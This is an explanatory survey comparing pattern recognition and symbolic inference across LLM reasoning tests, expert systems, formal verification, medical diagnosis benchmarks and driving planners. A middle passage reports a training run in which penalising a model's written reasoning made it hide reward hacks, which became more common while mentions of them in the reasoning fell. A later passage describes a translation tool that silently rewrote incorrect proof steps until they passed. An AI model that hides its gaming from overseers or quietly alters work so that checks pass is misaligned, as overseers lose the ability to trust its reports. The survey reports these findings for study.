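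For a doctor who uses such a system, a refusal is often the safest output. A guess supported by several paragraphs of plausible argument could be worse than the guess alone if the argument makes it more convincing.

### Do the written steps drive the answer?

A direct test of whether a model reasons or matches patterns is to put a mistake in the reasoning and let the model continue. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) did this with several types of error. Arithmetic mistakes had the largest effect, reducing accuracy by 18 per cent on average. Accuracy fell by 58 per cent for Ministral 3B and 56 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 97 to 89 per cent for Mistral Large. GPT-4o mini often carried the wrong number through to its answer.

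If a mistake planted in a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the answer must depend at least partly on that text. If the answer stays right, the model may have detected and corrected the mistake, as a careful reasoner would, or it may have worked out the answer internally and made little use of the text. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, although an explicit correction in later steps would favour the first.

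Interpretability researchers study whether models reason or match patterns by examining the computation inside the network. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is valid but was not the method it had used.

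Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more closely linked to the computation that produces the answer than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses that reasoning as input when it continues. If a problem needs more steps than the network can perform in one pass, the model must write out some intermediate results. On an easy problem, the written reasoning can contribute little to the answer.

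Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and what it does. A *reward hack* is a solution that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The wording stayed about the same in a comparable run where the scoring could not take the reasoning into account, so the scoring was probably the cause.

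This result complicates any plan to certify a system by reading its reasoning. If a developer finds "the image is unclear, so I will guess" in a diagnostic model's reasoning and penalises the sentence, the model may learn to omit it and keep guessing.

Even without such training, some models have considerable control over their reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score makes the absence of suspicious sentences in a model's reasoning less reassuring, although it does not mean that the model hides anything.

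### Two readings of the results

On one reading, language models match patterns, including abstract patterns of argument, and succeed when a problem resembles their training data. This explains why some small models did worse when the numbers in a problem changed, and why Gemma 2 9B's score dropped only when the worked examples were in their original format. It may also explain why the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did worse on the 2025 questions from two American mathematics competitions than on the 2024 ones, even though people found the 2025 questions easier. The 2024 questions may have leaked into the training data.

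The other reading is that models do carry out inference, but imperfectly. This explains why a short program corrected Phi-2's arithmetic, why Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled most where few sequences of moves worked, and why newer models ignored facts that were clearly irrelevant. It also fits the new proofs better. The models may have recalled many of the steps from old arguments, as mathematicians do, but combining them into a valid proof of an open problem takes much more than finding a similar case.

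Some results are consistent with both reasoning and pattern matching. If a model fails to carry out a method it was given, it could have been imitating solutions without following the method, or it could have followed the method and made a mistake somewhere in hundreds of moves. Models may also combine the two, recalling a familiar method and then applying it step by step.

The readings predict different results when a problem's familiarity changes but its difficulty doesn't. An experimenter could test a model on the Tower of Hanoi in its usual terms and in unfamiliar ones, such as moving shipments between three warehouses, and then do the same with a new puzzle that needs as many steps and has as few wrong turns. If accuracy depends mainly on the number of steps, the rewording should make little difference. If it depends on resemblance to known problems, the rewording should lower accuracy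 far more on the Tower of Hanoi than on the new puzzle.

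## Tests of rule-based and formally verified systems

A person can confirm that a rule-based program follows its rules by inspecting each step. The program can still fail if a rule is wrong or out of date, if it receives a false fact, or if its surroundings behave in a way its designers did not expect.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules was, roughly, that if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

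The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as that the organism was *Bacteroides*. It found the rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, either from other rules or by asking the doctor. If the doctor was certain of the first two conditions and gave the third a certainty of 0.8, MYCIN multiplied the lowest of the three values, 0.8, by 0.7 to get 0.56. If another rule supported *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6, because of the organism's shape and staining, the total became 0.56 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.82.

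A doctor could ask to see all of these steps. But the arithmetic treats the two rules as separate evidence, so if both depend on the same laboratory result, MYCIN counts that result twice and assigns too much certainty to its conclusion.

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior Stanford prescribers and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

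| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the prescription (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best specialist, so the results suggest that it was about as good as the specialists, not better. Its 65 per cent score does not measure reliability, because the cases were unusually hard and the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's advice.

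The test also left out grounding, because a person had read each patient's records and written the summary that supplied all of MYCIN's facts. A comparable test of a car's braking rules would give the rules a correct list of everyone on the road.

MYCIN never went into routine use, mainly because of obstacles unrelated to its reasoning. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation before clinical use. After the blinded test, Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to doctors, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. Hospitals had few electronic records, so a doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour. It was also unclear who would be liable for bad advice.

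### The cost of maintaining rules

XCON was a commercially successful expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to turn customers' orders into complete, working sets of parts. The company estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. XCON started with about 750 rules. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had about 6,200, and that roughly half of them changed every year as products changed, or about 12 per working day. Each change could also affect other rules, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs.

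Digital could afford a permanent team for this work. It also had a catalogue that listed every part exactly, so XCON had little trouble grounding its symbols in physical components. No such catalogue exists for what a car may encounter on a road.

Narrow rule sets are brittle outside their subject. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat gave the example of a skin disease program that would diagnose measles if someone answered its questions by describing a rusty car. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to give programs common sense by writing it down as explicit statements. Yuxi Liu estimated in 2025 that Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to reach 30 million statements. That is about seven minutes of work per statement, so the difficulty lay more in the number of statements required than in the time each one took. Cyc found some commercial uses but never reached the general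 understanding Lenat had hoped for.

### Bug hunts in verified software

Formal verification replaces trust in the programmer with a proof that a computer checks. Two studies tested how well this works by searching verified software for bugs.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) studied compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can introduce an error into braking software whose source code is correct. The researchers built a generator of random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

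Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. The tests found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in a front end that the proof did not cover. In one, CompCert treated −1 as larger than 1 because it used an unsigned comparison, in which −1 stands for a very large positive number. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction. The program that processed CompCert's output rejected the oversized numbers, so these bugs did no harm.

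Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the part of CompCert that optimises code, although they found bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. Their random test programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests did not cover how CompCert handles those.

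Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code, wrote tests, and simulated lost and duplicated messages. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it received half of one |
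| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A proof still succeeded after a change that let the server carry out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

One of the 11 involved a function generated from verified code. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not covered memory use. Braking software could fail similarly if its proof assumes that the recogniser sends all detected road users in one message. On a crowded street, the list may be long enough that the car's network splits it in two, and the proof would no longer apply.

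Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the duplicate-request problem by changing seven lines of the program and running the verifier again. The developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover duplicates, and that their definition of correctness did not require it to. Users who had read only that the system was "verified" could easily have assumed that the specification covered duplicates.

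All three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to establish exact proportions. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. They found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols and contrasted this with the many protocol bugs known in mature unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that the verified systems should be compared with systems on which developers had spent the same resources using other techniques. Neither bug hunt included such a system, so the results show where faults remain after verification, but not whether verification is the best use of a safety budget.

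*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many random inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program depended.

### Diagnosis by abduction

In *model-based diagnosis*, a program works out which parts of a machine are faulty from a description of how each part should behave. Reiter and, separately, de Kleer and Williams published the standard method in 1987. Consider a circuit with three components:

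- a multiplier, M, which computes *x* = *a* × *b*;
- an adder, A1, which computes *f* = *x* + *c*;
- an adder, A2, which computes *g* = *x* + *d*.

The inputs are *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 4 and *d* = 5. An engineer can measure *f* and *g* but not *x*, and finds that *f* = 12 and *g* = 11.

1. *Predict.* If every component works, *x* is 6, so *f* should be 10 and *g* should be 11. The value of *f* is wrong.
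2. *Find the conflicts.* A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working. M and A1 form one, because together they predict that *f* is 10. A1 and A2 form another. If A1 works, then *x* must be 12 − 4 = 8, and if A2 also works, *g* must be 13, but it is 11.
3. *Compute the smallest explanations.* A diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict. A1 belongs to both, so a fault in A1 is enough. Otherwise, M and A2 must both be faulty.

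If each component fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the single fault is about a thousand times as likely as the double fault. Measuring *x* would distinguish them, since *x* is 6 if only A1 is faulty and 8 if M and A2 are. The third step takes a lot of computation in a large machine, because finding the smallest set that includes a member of every conflict is NP-hard.

This is a weaker form of abduction than the one Kakas defines. "A1 is faulty" removes the contradiction, but it doesn't entail that *f* is 12. Designers can add descriptions of particular faults to get a full explanation, but the program may then miss a fault they did not describe. The method also depends on an accurate circuit diagram. If a drop of solder connects two wires that the diagram shows as separate, no component is faulty, but the program will report one as faulty.

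NASA used this method in space in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of a few days. Its diagnostic component, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. Engineers simulated three faults: an electronics unit that stopped responding, a sensor that gave false readings and a thruster that stuck shut. Remote Agent handled all three correctly. This showed that the method could work on a real spacecraft, but with only three trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate for such faults is 63 per cent.

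Remote Agent itself also had a real fault during the experiment. The component that carried out plans checked for a signal, found none and began to wait, but the signal had arrived between the check and the wait. It would have waited forever, so controllers stopped the experiment and later ran a shorter version. Before the flight, researchers had found the same type of error in another part of that component, using a program that searches through possible orders of events, but they hadn't run the program on the part that failed.

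### Learning rules from noisy examples

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) learns explicit rules from examples. The user supplies background facts *B*, positive examples and negative examples. The program searches for rules *H* that, together with *B*, entail every positive example and none of the negative ones.

In the crossing example, the background facts might record who is pushing what, and the examples might record who moved at walking pace. An ILP program could then learn "X moves at walking pace if X is pushing Y and Y is a bicycle". An engineer can read and check this rule. The rule also describes a relation between two objects, which is hard to express as a list of one object's features.

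The strict definition assumes that the data contain no errors. Suppose a log contains 500 people wheeling bicycles, and a tracking error makes one of them appear to move at 5 metres per second. That person becomes a negative example, so the program has to reject the rule or add a condition that happens to exclude them, such as "and Y is not red". If each example has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a log of 500 has a 0.7 per cent chance of containing no errors.

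Practical ILP programs therefore score rules and tolerate some mistakes. A simple score is the number of positive examples a rule covers, minus the number of negative examples it covers, minus the number of its conditions. The original rule covers 499 positive examples and one negative example, and has two conditions, so it scores 499 − 1 − 2 = 496. If 50 of the 499 people were pushing red bicycles, the version with the extra condition scores 449 − 0 − 3 = 446, and the program keeps the original. In 2018 Evans and Grefenstette trained a logical learner with the numerical methods used to train neural networks. On several small tasks it found correct or nearly correct rules even when they had deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the examples.

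Tolerating noise reduces safety. If the fast person in the log was actually running to catch a train, they affect the score no more than a tracking error would, so someone has to check the original recording.

### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to take far more work than ordinary programming. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about one person-day for every two lines of C. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

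In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, using tools from the company Theorem, had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

*Fuzz tests* run software on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a crash, and it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, they would have taken 18,000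 person-years, although machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary.

The two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally, for inputs under 64 MB and within a model of a particular processor and operating system. A library could satisfy such a specification even if it decompressed a file into the wrong text, as long as it didn't crash. Similar proofs for a car could rule out crashes in the braking software, but not a decision to keep driving when the car should stop.

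Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck in formal verification has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling the system. They write for a company that sells verification services, but studies of formal specifications support their conclusion.

### Wrong specifications

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two ways a formal specification can be wrong. It is *unsound* if it allows behaviour the user did not intend, and *incomplete* if it forbids behaviour the user did intend. "Brake for every pedestrian" is unsound if the definition of "pedestrian" excludes people wheeling bicycles. "Never move while anyone is within 50 metres" is incomplete, because it forbids nearly all city driving. No program can check that a specification is both sound and complete, because only the user knows what they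 intended.

People often write incorrect specifications, even in work meant as a reference for others. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. AI agents wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the official ones. When a proof failed, the agents looked for the reason. They found arguably wrong official specifications for 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. An earlier check based on automated testing had flagged only 18.

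The comparison with official specifications had also made the agents look much worse than they were. In its first run, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that it judged valid, but it could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the official ones. Sosso and colleagues inspected its work for evident errors but left the judgments of validity to the agent. For 13 further problems, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, so a specification could be valid and still not match the official one.

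Mathematicians have the same difficulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems in Lean, reports 291 corrected misstatements. Some errors make a statement easier to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found statements that omitted part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. A specification for a car would have a similar error if it assumed that nobody on the road is walking a bicycle. That assumption would make safe braking easier to prove, and the checker would accept the proof.

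Automatic translation into formal language can hide an error in the original by correcting it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, Lean rejected the translation because of the student's mistake, and the tool rewrote the step until Lean accepted it, which corrected the mistake without notifying anyone. An engineer who used such a tool on a faulty safety requirement might get back a proof of a different requirement.

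Developers can catch some of these errors by testing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write Lean copies of functions from Python's main implementation. The agents compared each copy with the real function on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs, and a second agent then reviewed the work. Such a comparison requires an existing program to serve as the reference. Attempting a proof also helps, because the attempt often fails if the specification is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites industrial projects in which specification defects made up a substantial share of the problems that proof attempts exposed.

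Fonseca and colleagues proposed another check: deliberately break the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. If an engineer deletes the code that brakes for cyclists and the verifier still accepts the program, the specification does not require braking for cyclists. The check reveals requirements that the program meets but the specification omits. If neither the program nor the specification covers people wheeling bicycles, there is no code to delete, so the check cannot reveal that omission.

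## Direct comparisons on the same task

Scores from separate experiments are hard to compare, because one system may have had easier cases or a more lenient marker. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of language models as diagnosticians. Reported accuracy varied widely, even between studies that used the same cases. In one study of 80 cases, two scorers agreed on only 66 per cent of the scores. The most direct evidence about pattern recognition and symbolic inference therefore comes from running both on the same cases and marking their answers the same way.

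Even when two systems are tested on the same task, whoever chooses the test cases can unintentionally decide which system scores higher. Suppose a rule-based car handles 99 per cent of ordinary crossings correctly but only 50 per cent of unusual ones, such as a person wheeling a bicycle, while a learned system handles 95 and 80 per cent. If 5 per cent of the test cases are unusual, the rule-based car scores about 97 per cent and the learned system about 94. If half are unusual, the learned system scores 87.5 per cent and the rule-based car 74.5. Their scores are equal when about 12 per cent of the cases are unusual.

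In driving, the simulator also matters, because a car that brakes or pulls out changes what the cars around it do, while a suggested diagnosis does not change the patient's symptoms.

### DXplain and two language models

DXplain is an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital first built in the 1980s. It profiles more than 2,680 diseases, with explicit weights for how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease, and a doctor can see which findings support a suggestion. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. The researchers work at the laboratory that developed DXplain. Three academic medical centres had written the cases from real patients over 20 years earlier. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases,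 so the language models are unlikely to have trained on them. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses.

| Right diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory data | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Anywhere on the list, without laboratory data | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| In the first five, with laboratory data | 39% | 36% | 22% |
| In the first five, without laboratory data | 28% | 19% | 28% |

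None of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory data, DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three cases, and a score of 72 per cent on 36 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 84 per cent.

Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge, who tested GPT-4 on the same cases and found the right diagnosis among its first six in 61 per cent of them. They describe this as close to their own 64 per cent, but that figure is for the first 25 diagnoses. In their test, ChatGPT-4 had the right diagnosis among its first five in only 36 per cent of cases, and a sixth diagnosis is unlikely to have raised that to 61. Differences in prompts, model versions or marking probably changed ChatGPT-4's score by more than the gap between it and DXplain.

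The systems also received different inputs. The language models read the case descriptions directly, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so people had to put each case into the system's terms, as with MYCIN. Six doctors marked the findings in the text, three to a case, and two of the researchers translated the findings that at least two doctors had marked. None of them knew the diagnoses.

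The three doctors nearly always agreed on what the findings were, but often disagreed about which were relevant. Only 20 per cent of the findings that at least one doctor considered relevant were chosen by all three. This affects how DXplain would perform in practice, because doctors currently enter only the findings they think are relevant. When the researchers did the same, DXplain's score with laboratory data fell from 72 to 64 per cent, level with ChatGPT-4.

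DXplain had profiles for all 36 correct diagnoses but still missed nine of them in every version of the test. In one case, the disease's profile lacked a finding that the patient had. In another, a patient with a torn aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted the duration too heavily against the right diagnosis. A person can find and correct errors like these one at a time, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. Together, the two language models listed six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed. A doctor who consulted all three systems would therefore have missed few diagnoses, but would have had to read up to 75 suggestions.

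### Larger tests and newer models

Newer models have long since replaced ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. TechTarget reports that GPT-5 scored 78 per cent overall in Rao and colleagues' tests on clinical cases, against 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A repeat of Feldman and colleagues' comparison using a current model could easily favour that model, although 36 cases would again be too few to detect a modest difference.

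Reese and colleagues compared language models with Exomiser on a much larger set of 5,213 published reports of patients with genetic diseases. Exomiser is a traditional system that many diagnostic laboratories use. It matches a patient's abnormalities against the listed features of each known disease. It normally uses genetic data too, but the researchers withheld these data because the language models could not have interpreted them in the same way.

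Human curators had already converted each report into standard medical terms. Exomiser received these terms, and seven language models received a written description that a program generated from them, so both methods depended on the curators' conversion. Another program matched each answer to a catalogue of diseases, which avoided disagreements between human markers.

Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.5 per cent of cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6 per cent. The difference is about 620 patients, far too many to be due to chance. The gap grew to nearly 22 percentage points when the researchers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten. The three models specialised for medicine did worse than the general-purpose models.

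The test may have favoured Exomiser more than clinical use would. A list of standard terms is the input Exomiser needs, while a language model can also use the details of a narrative. The matching program found no match for 6 per cent of the models' suggestions, so these could not count as correct. The models' training data may have included the published reports, which would have helped them, but Exomiser's disease profiles also draw on published cases. Several of the researchers had helped to develop Exomiser.

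The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since o1-preview dates from September 2024. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* used a newer model on 60 cases in August 2025. Its methods came from an earlier study that had included traditional systems, but all three tools it compared were based on language models. These studies therefore do not show whether the best current models have overtaken systems such as Exomiser.

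### Ranking diseases by correlation or by explanation

DXplain and Exomiser differ from language models in their knowledge, inputs and method of inference, so any of these could explain a difference in scores. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) changed only the inference, applying two methods to the same model of hundreds of diseases.

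The model was a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. Risk factors made diseases more or less likely, and diseases caused symptoms. Each disease a patient had some probability of producing a given symptom, independently of the patient's other diseases, and one cause was enough for the symptom to appear. Doctors and epidemiologists had supplied the links and their probabilities.

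The associative algorithm ranked diseases by the probability that the patient had them, given the evidence. The counterfactual algorithm ranked them by how the patient's symptoms would differ under a hypothetical change. One version estimated how many symptoms would disappear if the disease were cured, and the other estimated how many would remain if every other possible cause were absent. The two versions gave almost identical results.

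This example shows why the rankings can differ. Suppose that of 1,000 elderly smokers, 500 have emphysema, which in this example never causes chest pain, and 100 have angina, which causes chest pain in 80 per cent of those who have it. Other causes give chest pain to one in ten smokers, whether or not they have either disease. Then 82 of the 100 smokers with angina and 90 of the 900 without it will have chest pain, 172 in total.

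Among those 172 people, about 86 have emphysema (50 per cent) and 82 have angina (48 per cent), so the associative algorithm puts emphysema first. But curing emphysema would relieve nobody's chest pain. Curing angina would relieve it for 72 people (42 per cent), since the other ten with angina also have another cause for the pain. The counterfactual algorithm therefore puts angina first and gives emphysema a score of zero.

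Richens and colleagues tested both algorithms and 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Each doctor diagnosed at least 50 cases and could list as many diseases as they liked. The algorithms then gave lists of the same length for the same cases. The doctors' lists included the right disease 71.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the associative algorithm and 77.3 per cent for the counterfactual algorithm. The counterfactual algorithm's score placed it in the top quarter of the doctors.

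The counterfactual algorithm put the right disease first only 2.5 percentage points more often than the associative algorithm. Its main advantage was in choosing the candidates after the first, and with lists of more than five diseases it made about 30 per cent fewer errors. It ranked the right disease higher in 24.7 per cent of cases and lower in only 1.9 per cent. For very rare diseases, it ranked the right one higher in 32.9 per cent of cases.

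This is good evidence that the rule for selecting an explanation matters, and that rule is one of the least settled parts of abduction. Both algorithms used the same explicit, hand-built model, so the result is not evidence that symbolic inference beats neural recognition. The written cases may also have favored the counterfactual algorithm. Doctors wrote each one to represent a particular disease, so most of the symptoms probably had a single cause, whereas real patients often have unrelated complaints. The counterfactual algorithm also depends on the model having the right causal links, which data alone cannot establish. Babylon Health, which produced the research, had a commercial interest in automated diagnosis.

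### Rule-based and learned planners in nuPlan

In driving, most direct comparisons have used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It tests *planners*, which choose a car's path and speed once a recogniser has identified what is nearby. Each 15-second test scores the planner from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

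The simulator gives the planner the exact position and speed of everything, so the planner never has to work out whether a shape is a person with a bicycle. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner by following a simple rule. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), simulated pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because their behaviour is too hard to model.

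The rule for the reacting cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

*a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],

where *v* is its speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the safety margin. The designer chooses the exponent δ and the acceleration limit *a*. A car at its target speed with a gap of twice the safety margin slows gently, at *a*/4. If the gap is half the margin, it brakes at 4*a*, or 16 times as hard.

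Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a planner called PDM-Closed on this rule. It applies IDM with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds and chooses the best. It predicts that everyone else will keep moving at their current velocity. This avoids applying a rider's speed to someone wheeling a bicycle, because the simulator supplies the person's actual speed. But it doesn't predict when someone at the kerb is about to step out.

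PDM-Closed scored 92 when the other cars reacted and 93 when they repeated the recording. The best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72 and 73, below even plain IDM, which scored 77 and 76. The learned planners were trained to predict where the human driver went, which turned out to be a different skill from driving. A small network that predicted human paths better than any other planner scored only 54 and 50 when it controlled the car, because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

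A combination of PDM-Closed and a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition, but it drove exactly as PDM-Closed did alone. The learned component changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering and speed control did not use. It raised the combination's score for predicting human paths, but the win is not evidence that adding the component improved the driving.

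The test also suited PDM-Closed. It chose its paths with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's, and the reacting cars followed the same IDM rule PDM-Closed was built on. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that these cars were unrealistically passive. They also note that PDM-Closed could not change lanes, so its score of 92 suggests that the test cases seldom required lane changes.

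### Rare scenarios

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) created a harder test, interPlan, in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They first searched the existing cases for difficult ones, collecting 51 in which PDM-Closed had scored below 60, but most were not useful for this. In 20 the simulator had failed, for example by starting the car off the road, and in eight the other cars had behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Another 13 were ordinary situations in which the planner had made a basic mistake. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging cars, and several of those happened because other road users failed to react.

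Researchers made 80 new driving scenarios by adding obstacles, people or new destinations to recorded scenes. The score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell to 42, which was still the highest among the existing planners. The best learned planners scored 25. Nearly all the planners scored zero at accident sites, where they had to drive around crashed cars.

In ten of the scenarios, pedestrians stepped into the road as the car approached. Plain IDM scored 66 on these and PDM-Closed scored 48. PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when evaluating speeds, and in two scenarios a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping. But ten scenarios are too few for a reliable ranking. A learned planner that received no information about other road users scored 56, so some of its successes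 must have been luck.

Hallgarten and colleagues also combined PDM-Closed with a language model. Once a second, the language model chose a manoeuvre from a list, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and PDM-Closed worked out the path. With a small Llama model, this raised the overall score to 53, but the pedestrian score stayed at 48. Language models that had to produce the path themselves scored no more than 22. The hybrid sometimes alternated between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck, and the language model's choice often contradicted its written analysis of the scene.

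Scores under the interPlan name are not always comparable. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), for example, used 335 scenarios instead of 80.

### Changing the simulated traffic

By 2025, learned planners had nearly caught up with rule-based ones on nuPlan's ordinary cases. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that learned by trial and error in the simulator instead of by imitating people. It scored 90.6 with reacting traffic, against just over 92 for PDM-Closed. The weak results of 2023 were therefore at least partly due to training by imitation rather than to learning in general.

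In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which had controlled the other cars, with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. They tested the same planners on a random set of cases and a hard set.

| Planner | Random cases, rule-based traffic | Random cases, learned traffic | Hard cases, rule-based traffic | Hard cases, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
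| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recording of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

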